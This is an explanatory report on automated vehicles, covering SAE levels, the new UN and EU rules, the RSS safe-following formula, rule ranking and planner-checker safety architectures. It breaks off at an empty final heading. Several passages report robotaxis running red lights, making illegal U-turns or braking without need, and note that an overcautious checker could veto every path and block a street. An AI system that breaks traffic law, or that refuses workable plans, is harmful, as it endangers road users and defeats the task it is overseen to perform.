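# Predictable behaviour and human override in automated vehicles

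## Automated driving, human override and the rules that govern them

An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is active. People who share the road with the vehicle, ride in it or assess it need to anticipate what it will do, so its designers aim for consistent behaviour. People can also overrule the system in several ways. A person at the wheel can steer or brake, a remote assistant can send advice, a police officer can wave the vehicle down, and a regulator or court can step in later. Consistency and override both serve safety, but they can conflict.

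While an ADS is holding its lane beside a lorry on a motorway, the person in the driver's seat might pull the wheel towards the lorry. The person may have seen debris coming from the other side that the sensors missed, or may have fallen asleep and slumped against the wheel. If the vehicle yields at once to a sleeping person, it will hit the lorry, whose driver has no warning because the car had been keeping a steady course. If the vehicle resists, it may block the only correct response to the debris. A sensor in the steering column can measure how hard and how long the person pulls, but that is weak evidence of why. The designers have to decide in advance how the vehicle will respond, whether the person is alert or asleep.

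### Who must act when something goes wrong

How the vehicle should respond to the pull depends partly on the job of the person in the seat. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the usual vocabulary for these jobs in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The simplest way to tell the levels apart is by who must act when something goes wrong.

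At Levels 0, 1 and 2, the driver must respond immediately when something goes wrong, without waiting for a prompt. A Level 0 car has no sustained automation, though it may warn the driver or brake in an emergency. Driver assistance systems either steer or control speed at Level 1 and do both at Level 2, but the human watches the road throughout and remains the driver. At Level 3, the automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving within set limits, and the person in the seat becomes a fallback user, who need not watch the road but must take over when prompted. A Level 4 ADS also drives within set limits, but it must bring the vehicle to safety by itself, so the occupants may sleep. A Level 5 ADS has no such limits and can drive wherever a competent human could. From Level 3 upwards, SAE International also counts crash avoidance as part of the ADS's work.

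SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Truck and Bus Automated Vehicle Systems* (2025) makes explicit that a level belongs to the feature in use, not to the car. A car could offer Level 2 in town and Level 3 on the motorway, so a person pulling on the wheel would be a driver in town and a fallback user on the motorway. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that drivers mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving. Some then distrust the system and switch it off, and others trust it too much and stop paying attention. Many drivers are at risk. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* gives a Chinese government figure of 70.5 per cent for the penetration of Level 2 systems in passenger vehicles.

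The automation levels describe a person's duty to act, so regulators have had to decide separately whether someone with no such duty may intervene anyway. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, for instance, let a car with both manual and automated modes switch between them only at a standstill.

SAE International has revised J3016 several times. It made the 2021 revision jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists a clearer line between Levels 3 and 4 and new terms for remote support among the main changes. A 2026 edition appears once in the UN's papers, as the topic "SAE J3016-2026" on an agenda for a meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026, posted on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The agenda does not describe any changes, and the definitions above are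 those of April 2021. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, review how the taxonomy has evolved and what its critics object to.

### The driving task and its limits

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines the remaining terms. The dynamic driving task covers "all real time operational functions and tactical functions required to operate the vehicle". Operational functions include steering to stay in a lane and braking for an emerging hazard. Tactical functions include choosing a lane, accepting a gap and overtaking. Choosing the destination is strategic and falls outside the task.

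In 2022 the European Commission separated operational from tactical functions by time scale, with milliseconds for operational functions and seconds for tactical ones. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) dropped the time scales and defined operational functions as controlling the vehicle's motion and tactical functions as perceiving the surroundings and planning manoeuvres. Both versions help to sort human interventions. The more directly an intervention controls the vehicle's motion, the less time there is to check whether it is a good idea. A pull on the wheel replaces an operational function, a command to overtake changes a tactical decision, and a new destination does not change the driving itself.

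The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which the makers designed the system, including roads, places, times of day, weather, and the presence or absence of certain traffic. An ADS may be unable to continue when it reaches the edge of that domain or a component fails. A Level 3 system then issues a transition demand to the fallback user. A Level 4 system must itself reach a minimal risk condition, which the European Commission defines as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". Some risk remains, since a car stopped in a live lane is an obstacle. Drafters of the new UN rules prefer the term "mitigated risk condition". One late amendment, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* summarises, replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

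### Predictable to whom, and contested how

Different people need to predict different things about an automated vehicle. A lorry driver sharing the road with an automated car needs to know that it will keep its lane, signal before leaving it and not brake without reason. The occupant needs to know when the car will ask for help, how it will respond to a pull on the wheel, and who is driving at any given moment. An assessor, such as an approval authority, needs to predict how the vehicle will behave in far more situations than anyone can test. For that purpose, the Commission relies heavily on traffic scenarios, which it divides into nominal, critical and failure scenarios, and it supplements the tests with the manufacturer's own documentation.

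These interests can conflict. A car that ignored every pull would be easy for the lorry driver to predict but alarming for the occupant. A car that weighed each pull against an estimate of the occupant's alertness might serve both of them better, but the assessor would have many more cases to examine, and the occupant would find it harder to predict what a pull would do.

People also contest a vehicle's decisions at different moments. An override is a human input that replaces or changes what the system is doing at that moment. An instruction from outside leaves the ADS in control of steering and braking, as when a remote assistant suggests a way round an obstruction or a police officer signals the vehicle to stop. The Commission makes this distinction when it defines a "remote intervention operator" as a person elsewhere who may request a stop or confirm a manoeuvre but "shall not drive"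 the vehicle. A challenge comes after the event, when a regulator, a court or an injured person demands an explanation, a correction or a penalty. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the new UN rules provide for such challenges by requiring every vehicle to record safety-relevant data. Nobody has time to check an override, but it can prevent an imminent crash. Although a challenge comes too late for that, it can change every vehicle that runs the same software.

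### The main instruments

The rules come from two UN treaties, the EU and private standards bodies. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law-firm blog, explains the difference between the treaties. Regulations under the 1958 Agreement bind the countries that apply them, and those countries recognise one another's approvals. Global technical regulations (GTRs) under the 1998 Agreement are templates that each country must turn into domestic law. The United States, China and Canada belong to the 1998 Agreement but not the 1958 Agreement.

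| Instrument | Scope | Legal force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function | Binding where 1958 parties apply it; on the EU's compulsory list | In force January 2021 |
| UN Regulation 171 | Driver control assistance, Level 2 | As above; in the EU, only if the maker fits such a system | In force September 2024; amended series voted June 2026 |
| UN Regulation 185 | ADS from Level 3 up, in cars, buses, goods vehicles and light four-wheelers | Binding where 1958 parties apply it | Voted 24 June 2026; in force about 30 January 2027 at the earliest |
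| UN GTR 26 | ADS from Level 3 up, in passenger and goods vehicles | Template for 1998 parties | Established 24 June 2026 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles in set areas, on set routes or in valet parking | Directly binding in all member states | In force September 2022; amended March 2026 |
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems | Voluntary | 2011; second edition 2018 |
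| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a fault, such as sensor limits or foreseeable misuse | Voluntary | 2022 |
| UL 4600 | What a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover | Voluntary | First edition 2020 |
| IEEE 2846 | Assumptions about other road users' behaviour, for use in safety models | Voluntary | 2022 |

Even specialists confuse the boundary between Regulations 157 and 171. Inside Global Tech classifies Regulation 157 as driver assistance, whereas the Commission names it as the instrument for approving the ADS of automated vehicles. The Commission is right, because a lane-keeping system under Regulation 157 performs the whole driving task while active.

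ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 divide hazards by whether they result from a malfunction, and the EU regulation makes the same distinction. The Commission uses "functional safety" for hazards caused by malfunctions and "operational safety" for hazards that arise when everything is working, including those from foreseeable errors by the occupants. Operational safety therefore covers an occupant falling asleep and slumping against the wheel, which the manufacturer has to plan for even though nothing in the car has failed.

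Until recently, the EU let manufacturers sell fully automated vehicles only in small series, with at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) removed that limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h.

### Approval before sale or certification by the maker

Under type approval, which the EU and Japan use, a manufacturer submits a vehicle design to a public authority before selling the vehicle. The authority, or a technical service that works for it, assesses the design against the rules and issues a certificate. One authority's approval can then allow the vehicle to be sold in many countries. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Swiss delegate asked in January 2026 whether a paragraph on the authorities' powers in the draft of Regulation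 185 would also apply to an authority that receives an approval from abroad. The British delegate replied that it would apply only to the authority that grants the approval.

The United States requires no such approval before sale. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces the standards afterwards by testing vehicles, investigating defects and ordering recalls. A European authority can therefore examine a maker's choice about the contested steering wheel before the first sale, while an American regulator may first learn of it from a crash report. As of May 2026 no federal safety rule for ADS was in force, according to Inside Global Tech. The older standards still apply, though some fit unconventional designs badly. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research*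 (2025) describes a project that reviewed 81 of them to find out how they apply to such designs and where makers may struggle to demonstrate conformity.

GTR 26 has to work under both systems, so its drafters replaced the words "approval authority" with "assessment" in one paragraph, as GlobalAutoRegs records. It requires slightly more of governments than a template would. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party is expected to begin a national process for adopting all or part of a new GTR. A party that concludes it cannot do so must give the UN forum the reason in writing.

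### How the UN adopted its rules for automated driving

The drafting took about a decade, including early work on steering systems. The working group had co-chairs from Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the last two years it held eleven hybrid and twenty-four online meetings, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The two texts share their technical requirements, which rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on audits of the manufacturer, monitoring in service and a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe).

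In March 2026, late in the drafting, some provisions were still in square brackets, which the UN uses to mark unsettled text. In May the experts reviewing the drafts noticed that the working group had left out agreed content from one of its own papers, and they prepared revisions. At the same meeting an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals among "other road users". Some participants asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects, and the meeting deferred the question to July.

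On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, known as WP.29, adopted both instruments. According to the Council of the European Union, a regulation under the 1958 Agreement needs a qualified majority of the parties present and voting, while a GTR needs consensus. Twelve parties voted for the GTR, including the United States, China, the EU, Japan and Russia. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The forum also passed 92 amendments to adapt older regulations to vehicles with an ADS, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

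Regulation 185 cannot enter into force before about 30 January 2027, although UN News expected the new framework to do so in roughly one month. The vote in June settled the text, but under the 1958 Agreement the parties then have six months to object. That period started with the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), the treaty's depositary, which is dated 30 July 2026. If more than one-fifth of the parties have objected by the end of the period, the regulation fails. Otherwise it counts as adopted and enters into force the same day, except for parties that have objected or have given notice that they will not apply it yet.

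China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems takes effect on 1 July 2027. Global Times reports that it adds more detailed technical requirements and a uniform set of test scenarios to the core of the UN rules.

The UN texts will also change. A request for a new mandate, posted on GlobalAutoRegs, sets out at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. The agenda for The Hague already includes user safety, interaction with other road users, and the switch from automated driving to driver assistance.

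## How predictable driving is defined and calculated

The new UN rules contain few fixed tests, so a manufacturer has to define safe and predictable driving and then show that its vehicle drives that way. Some engineers do this by calculating the distances a vehicle must keep from others. Regulators more often compare the vehicle with a careful human driver. Both methods depend on assumptions about what other road users will do.

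### Why counting miles is not enough

One way to test whether an automated vehicle is safe is to drive it a very long way and count the crashes. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driving technology company Mobileye, calculated the distance needed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They put the risk of a fatal accident with a human driver in the United States at about one in a million per hour. At an average of 30 miles per hour, an automated vehicle would have to cover 30 million miles before anyone could claim that it matched that rate. They thought society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer, which raises the distance to 30 billion miles.

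Even those distances would give weak evidence. A vehicle that averages one fatal accident per million hours still has about a 37 per cent chance of driving a million hours without one. Testers would also have to start again after any change to the planning software.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubted that simulation could fill the gap. Even if engineers showed that a simulator reproduces the accident rate of one version of the software, the next version might occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not model that confusion. They also thought that makers could tune a vehicle to pass a known list of test scenarios. The UN rules nevertheless accept virtual tests if the tools meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

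### A safe following distance, term by term

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed rules that an engineer can check in any given situation. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS aims to ensure that the vehicle never causes a crash and can make up for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. It does not guarantee that the vehicle will never be in a crash, because a car with traffic on every side cannot avoid a neighbouring car that swerves into it, and the only way to rule out that situation is not to drive.

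The model has five rules. A driver should not hit anyone from behind, should not cut in recklessly, should treat right of way as something that others give, should take care where visibility is poor, and should avoid any crash that can be avoided without causing another.

The rule about hitting someone from behind leads to a formula for a safe gap between cars. Suppose one car follows another in a single lane, and the front car suddenly brakes at the maximum rate assumed in the model. The rear car takes a moment to respond and may still be speeding up before it does. It then brakes to a stop, perhaps more gently than the front car. The gap before braking was safe if the cars do not touch.

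Write *v* for the rear car's speed and *u* for the front car's. Let *ρ* be the rear car's response time and *a* its greatest acceleration during that time. Let *b* be the braking that the rear car is sure to achieve, and *B* the hardest braking that it expects from the front car. The smallest safe gap *d* is then:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, vρ at its original speed plus ½aρ² because it accelerates. By then its speed has risen to v + aρ. A car that brakes steadily at *b* from speed *w* stops in a distance of w² / (2b), which gives the third term. The last term is the front car's stopping distance. It reduces the safe gap because the front car keeps moving forward as it brakes.

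The formula compares only the cars' final positions, which is enough because the cars cannot collide earlier and end up apart. The front car brakes harder, so after the two speeds become equal, it is slower than the rear car and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or at the end.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond, accelerating at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². While responding, the rear car covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s. It needs another 55.125 m to stop, while the front car stops in 25 m. The safe gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.125 − 25, or about 40.4 m, which is about two seconds' driving. The table shows how much the safe gap depends on the inputs.

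| Change to the example | Safe gap | Driving time at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m | 2.0 s |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 22.0 m | 1.1 s |
| Rear car takes 1 s to respond instead of 0.5 | 56.5 m | 2.8 s |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 45.4 m | 2.3 s |
| Front car may stop instantly | 65.4 m | 3.3 s |

Better brakes on the rear car almost halve the gap, to 22.0 m, but only if everyone can rely on them. The rear car's maker can test that car's brakes on dry, wet and icy roads, but not the brakes of every car it will follow, so the figure of 8 m/s² for the front car's braking is an assumption. If the front car brakes harder than that, the guarantee fails and the cars may collide.

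Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if a manufacturer protected itself by assuming the worst, its vehicles would treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. They argue that regulators should choose the assumed values, because these determine what any driver, human or robotic, may assume about the others.

### What the proof covers

When the gap becomes too small, for instance because the front car brakes, RSS prescribes a response. The rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during its response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. It may not set off again while the gap is unsafe. As long as the assumptions hold, a car that starts with a safe gap and always follows these rules cannot hit the car ahead. A safe gap by definition leaves room for the response, so each dangerous episode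 ends with the gap safe again or the rear car stopped. The same argument then applies to the next episode.

Under RSS, a car can work out its response to each of its neighbours separately and then obey the strictest limit. This works only because the rules never require opposite actions. If a car had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, a car between a braking car and a tailgater would have to accelerate and brake at once.

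Because of this choice, the single-lane rule only requires the front car not to reverse or brake harder than the assumed maximum. An automated car that brakes sharply at a shadow on the road complies, and if the driver behind was following too closely, RSS assigns the responsibility to that driver. The formula can show that a gap is safe, but it does not make the front car's braking easier to anticipate.

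*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves the rules for following and braking with KeYmaera X, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems. It also translates the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, and uses monitors to measure whether simulated cars behave as the model predicts. A proof like this covers every case within the model, which test driving cannot do at any mileage, but it still depends on the value chosen for the front car's brakes.

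### Choosing what to assume about others

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes standards, addressed these assumptions in IEEE 2846, which requires a vehicle's safety model to allow for "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour by others. An overview of the draft (IEEE, 2022) defines this as behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". Any pedestrian on a pavement could leap sideways into the road, but drivers do not plan for every pedestrian to do so.

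The standard covers common situations, such as following another vehicle, passing close beside one, meeting oncoming traffic, and approaching a junction where a parked bus or a building blocks the view. For each situation, it lists the aspects of other road users' movement for which the model must assume a limit. A vehicle behind another must assume a maximum for the leader's braking, which is the *B* of the RSS formula. A vehicle with traffic both ahead and behind must also assume the follower's longest response time, highest acceleration and weakest braking. The maker therefore has to consider the driver behind, even though the RSS rule puts the burden on that driver.

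IEEE 2846 expresses its limits as symbols and does not give them values. One maker could assume that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and another could assume 10 m/s², and both would have made the kind of assumption the standard requires. The standard also sets no pass mark for any situation. The amount of risk a vehicle takes depends on the values left open, so the working group claimed too much when it described its standard as the only one that provides a framework for acceptable risk. Its reason was that the other standards deal with how to design and test a vehicle.

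According to the working group, only two such numbers existed in regulation in early 2022. German rules allow the assumption that cars ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², which would put the gap in the worked example at 45.4 m. UN Regulation 157 classes any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. The UN figure is less useful here than the group suggested, because it concerns the automated car's own braking, not the behaviour of other road users.

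It can be hard to choose a value for pedestrian speed. The group reviewed 30 technical documents and found average walking speeds of 1.5 to 1.93 m/s at crossings, and a maximum of 12.4 m/s for people running across a junction, which is about the top speed of the best sprinters. A pedestrian 3 m from the car's path would reach it in two seconds at 1.5 m/s, but in a quarter of a second at 12.4 m/s. A vehicle that planned for the higher speed would have to drive very slowly past any pavement with people on it.

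IEEE has since published a recommended practice on choosing values, numbered 3321 (IEEE, 2024). It covers how to find values for a given situation, update them as the situation changes, and check the choice by analysing how the safety model then behaves. IEEE also lists a first amendment to the original standard, dated 2025.

Better data cannot settle the choice completely. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as a line between assertive driving, which a society permits, and aggressive driving, which it forbids. On that view, the line is social and could reasonably differ between countries.

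### The competent and careful driver

Regulators have mostly asked how a good human driver would perform, rather than setting these values one at a time. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, quantifies that performance for some situations. When another car cuts in, its guidance models a driver who takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The automated system must avoid any crash that this driver could have avoided.

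Regulation 185 and its counterpart, GTR 26, cover automated driving in general. They require the system to be free of unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft set no single performance measure for this standard.

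GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises the UN's draft guidance on how to use the benchmark. Under this guidance, the careful driver is a "general concept", and manufacturers should explain how they apply it and how they allow for national differences. They may start from a reference driver, from the vehicle's behaviour or from both, and the guidance presumes no approach to be better than another. For instance, a manufacturer could build a driver model like the one in Regulation 157, or show that its vehicle keeps an RSS gap. If it uses data on real drivers, it has to select and interpret the data properly. Data on all drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones, so a vehicle could be safer than the average driver without being as safe as a careful one.

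The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same benchmark. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act also requires these vehicles to travel legally, but it defines this as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence, which leaves room for an occasional breach.

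A flexible benchmark suits a technology that is still changing, but it makes the assessor's work harder because two makers may use quite different evidence to claim that they match a careful driver. Some guidance proposed in GlobalAutoRegs (2026) would narrow the differences. The European Commission proposed that tests involving other road users cover a broad range of real behaviour. SAE International proposed that a maker analyse the cause of any collision during testing and, if the system had contributed, show before approval how it had dealt with the problem.

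### Disrupting traffic

A vehicle could have fewer crashes than a careful driver and still be a nuisance, for example by waiting at a junction until the road was empty. Paragraph 6.1.2.3 of the draft UN text therefore includes a requirement about unreasonable disruption of traffic.

All driving disrupts other people a little. A car that joins a motorway or brakes for a red light may make others slow down. In April 2026 the UK proposed two changes to the draft guidance to account for this, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). One was to replace the words "prevent normal interaction" with "allow normal interaction". The other was to acknowledge that ordinary manoeuvres "may technically require" others to adjust their speed. With these changes, an automated vehicle could use a slip road, slow for traffic lights or wait to turn across oncoming traffic without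 breaching the requirement.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made a similar point about lane changes in 2017. A vehicle that changed lanes only when nobody else had to adjust would be careful in one sense, but in most societies it would hold up traffic. They also thought very defensive driving confuses human drivers. If they are right, more caution can make a vehicle harder for other road users to predict.

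The UK's proposal explains which disruptions are normal but gives no threshold for an unreasonable one, such as a number of seconds or delayed cars. The guidance is still a draft and creates no obligations of its own. In September 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles sent a revised version to WP.29, which may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

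### When the vehicle cannot obey every rule

Traffic rules can also conflict. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues proposed deciding in advance which rule should take priority. They described a simplified version of the method used by their employer, the self-driving car company nuTonomy.

Each rule in a rulebook gives a possible outcome a score for how badly it breaks the rule, and zero means full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count how long the car spends above the limit, so that if there is a good reason to speed, the car does so only briefly. A rule against hitting people might measure the energy of the impact, so that the car would still slow down as much as possible if it could not avoid a collision. The designers then rank the rules. If the rules form a single list, the car compares its options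 on the most important rule and considers the next rule only when there is a tie.

Suppose a car comes upon an obstruction too late to stop. The car can avoid a collision only by illegally crossing a double solid line into the opposite lane, which is empty. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses.

If a vehicle is approaching in the other lane, both options end in a collision. Censi and colleagues show how a designer could rank collisions that are the car's fault as worse than others. The car would then stay in its lane and hit the obstruction. In a simulation of an unavoidable collision, the car took a different path when the rulebook ranked collisions by fault than when it treated both kinds equally.

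The ranking also matters when nobody is in immediate danger. If an obstruction leaves just enough room to pass within the lane, the car will stay in its lane when that ranks above keeping a generous distance from obstacles, and cross the line when distance ranks higher. If the obstruction fills the whole lane, the car will cross the line under either ranking, because a blocked path ranks worst in both.

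An assessor with a complete ranking of the rules can work out in advance what the car should do. Designers may leave some rules unranked, which gives the software more freedom but makes its choices harder to foresee. Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulators set the priorities after a public debate. They would keep the safety rules at the top and let a car use local data to learn lesser matters, such as how much room drivers usually leave when they pass an obstacle. Some vehicles also have a separate safety checker that can reject plans that break safety rules.

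### Waymo's more assertive driving

A car has good reason to cross a solid line when something blocks its way. Human drivers also bend the rules just to keep moving, and an automated car that never does so may surprise them. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has made its cars drive more like humans.

Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told The Wall Street Journal that the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" (*Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, 2025). He said Waymo needed this to expand in San Francisco, where the streets are busy and overly passive cars disrupt traffic. His argument resembles the one behind the UN's disruption clause.

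Some people noticed the change. A pedestrian named Schreiber told the newspaper that a Waymo surprised him by accelerating as soon as he had walked past the front of it on a crossing. He guessed correctly that the company had changed the programming. NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) mentions abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns. Futurism, a technology news site, also reports that Waymos have run red lights, and cites a witness who saw two of them weave between lanes at speed. The article argues that the company is damaging the reputation for safety that the case for automated cars depends on.

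The critics treat different kinds of behaviour as the same. Moving off promptly after a pedestrian has passed is assertive, and many human drivers do it. Ludwick's argument about busy streets can justify that, but it is hard to see how it could justify running a red light. The reports also rely on a few witnesses and do not show how often the cars did any of these things.

Schreiber's surprise suggests another drawback of changing how the cars drive. He expected a Waymo to behave a certain way, and the company changed that behaviour without his knowing. Unlike human drivers, who change their habits one at a time, a whole fleet can change with one software update. Even if the new style is closer to human driving, people who had learned the old one will misjudge the cars for a while.

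### Do automated vehicles surprise other drivers?

Crash records offer a broader test than witnesses do. If automated cars often brake unexpectedly, other drivers should hit them from behind more often. A common check is the share of a fleet's crashes in which another vehicle hit the fleet's car from behind, but this share can mislead. For example, human drivers might have ten crashes per million miles, three of them of this kind, while an automated fleet has four, two of them of this kind. Other drivers hit the fleet's cars from behind less often per mile, yet its share is higher, at 50 per cent against 30, only because it has fewer crashes of other kinds.

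In a study published in 2025, Waymo's own researchers compared the crash rate per mile of its cars with a human benchmark. The study covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, and divided the crashes into 11 types. Waymo's cars did not have a significantly higher rate than the benchmark for any type. That counts against the idea that the cars cause many crashes by surprising people, although a company's study of its own product needs independent checking. The data also end before the driving that the witnesses described. Crash rates cannot isolate the effect of surprise, since a driver looking at a phone may hit a car that is behaving predictably.

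In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after two motorcyclists ran into the back of Zoox vehicles that had braked suddenly. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in 2025 to change the software. Under the single-lane rule of RSS, a motorcyclist who follows too closely is responsible for the crash. NHTSA instead examined whether the Zoox vehicles' braking was a defect.

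## When one part of the software overrules another

An automated vehicle can brake hard even when its main planning software has chosen a smooth path, because a separate check meant to catch the planner's mistakes may reject that path. The check can make mistakes too, and designers who worry about false alarms may weaken it until it does nothing in a real emergency. Uber's engineers made a similar choice for the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

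### From the sensors to the brakes

An ADS repeats the same cycle several times a second, each time with new sensor data. Suppose a cyclist ahead of the car is riding towards a parked van. In the perception step, the software combines data from cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It identifies the cyclist and the van and works out their positions and speeds. In the prediction step, it estimates where each will go next, and the most likely outcome is that the cyclist will pull out around the van. The planner then proposes a trajectory, which is a path with a time for each point. In this case, the car would slow down and stay behind the cyclist. Another piece of software may check the trajectory before the controllers turn it into commands for the steering, brakes and accelerator.

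Errors in one part of the software carry through to the next. If the perception software labels a cyclist beside the kerb as a stationary object, the prediction software will predict that the cyclist stays there, and the planner may steer the vehicle past just as the cyclist pulls out.

Many newer systems learn several of these steps together. An end-to-end planner is a neural network that goes from sensor data to a trajectory, and a vision-language-action (VLA) model also outputs its reasoning or intended manoeuvre in words. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a mixed design in which one component fuses sensor data for fast reactions and a vision-language model interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle on an otherwise clear road. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what others will do and to generate trajectories, which a separate layer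 verifies. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, warns that even the best AI models "still hallucinate". Waymo competes with companies that rely on a single end-to-end system, so it has a commercial reason to stress this danger.

### A planner that proposes and a checker that can veto

A standard design for such a check is the Simplex architecture, often called "doer and checker". A complex controller normally drives, a simple and cautious one serves as a backup, and a monitor selects which of them commands the vehicle. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed the design for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while a system was running. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*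 (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

This design lets a manufacturer use a planner that nobody can fully verify. A large neural network has far too many possible inputs to test, but engineers can examine a small monitor and a backup that does little more than stop the car. They can also prove properties of the combination, and *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) sets out a logic for doing so. The monitor could use RSS to reject any plan that leaves less than the safe gap.

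The hard part is deciding when to switch to the backup. A car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop. If the monitor waits until an obstacle is 40 m away, the backup can't stop the car in time. If the monitor switches at 80 m, it will interrupt many plans that would have been safe. *An Empirical Analysis* tests one solution, which is to calculate every position that the car and other vehicles could reach in the next moments. The monitor switches if the car's possible positions overlap an obstacle or another vehicle's possible positions.

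Engineers also differ over how much they must prove about the backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that thoroughly verifies the backup, the monitor and the switching logic, and another that assumes nothing about the backup. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, took the second approach and replaced the advance proof with checks while the system runs, so even the backup can be a neural network. In one of their case studies, the architecture provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands.

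A checker needs to know where the obstacles are, how they might move and how well the car can brake on the road surface. If it gets that information from the planner's perception software, it will miss any pedestrian that the software misses. *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, proposes a small "trusted base" made up of the monitor, the sensor hardware and the low-level controls, which would keep the whole vehicle safe whatever the rest of the software did. By contrast, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the company's validation layer as AI-based, although the layer checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. An AI-based checker can probably judge more situations than a simple one, but it is harder to verify, and ease of verification was the original reason for having a checker.

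A checker that approves a bad plan may let the car crash, while rejecting a good one may make the car brake for nothing and be hit from behind. Designers usually make the checker stricter than the planner and accept some needless vetoes. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing checkers concentrate on collisions and the edges of the road, and do not test whether the vehicle can still complete its trip. A car could therefore reject every path around a delivery van and block the street without breaking any of its safety limits.

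### Holding a plan or changing it

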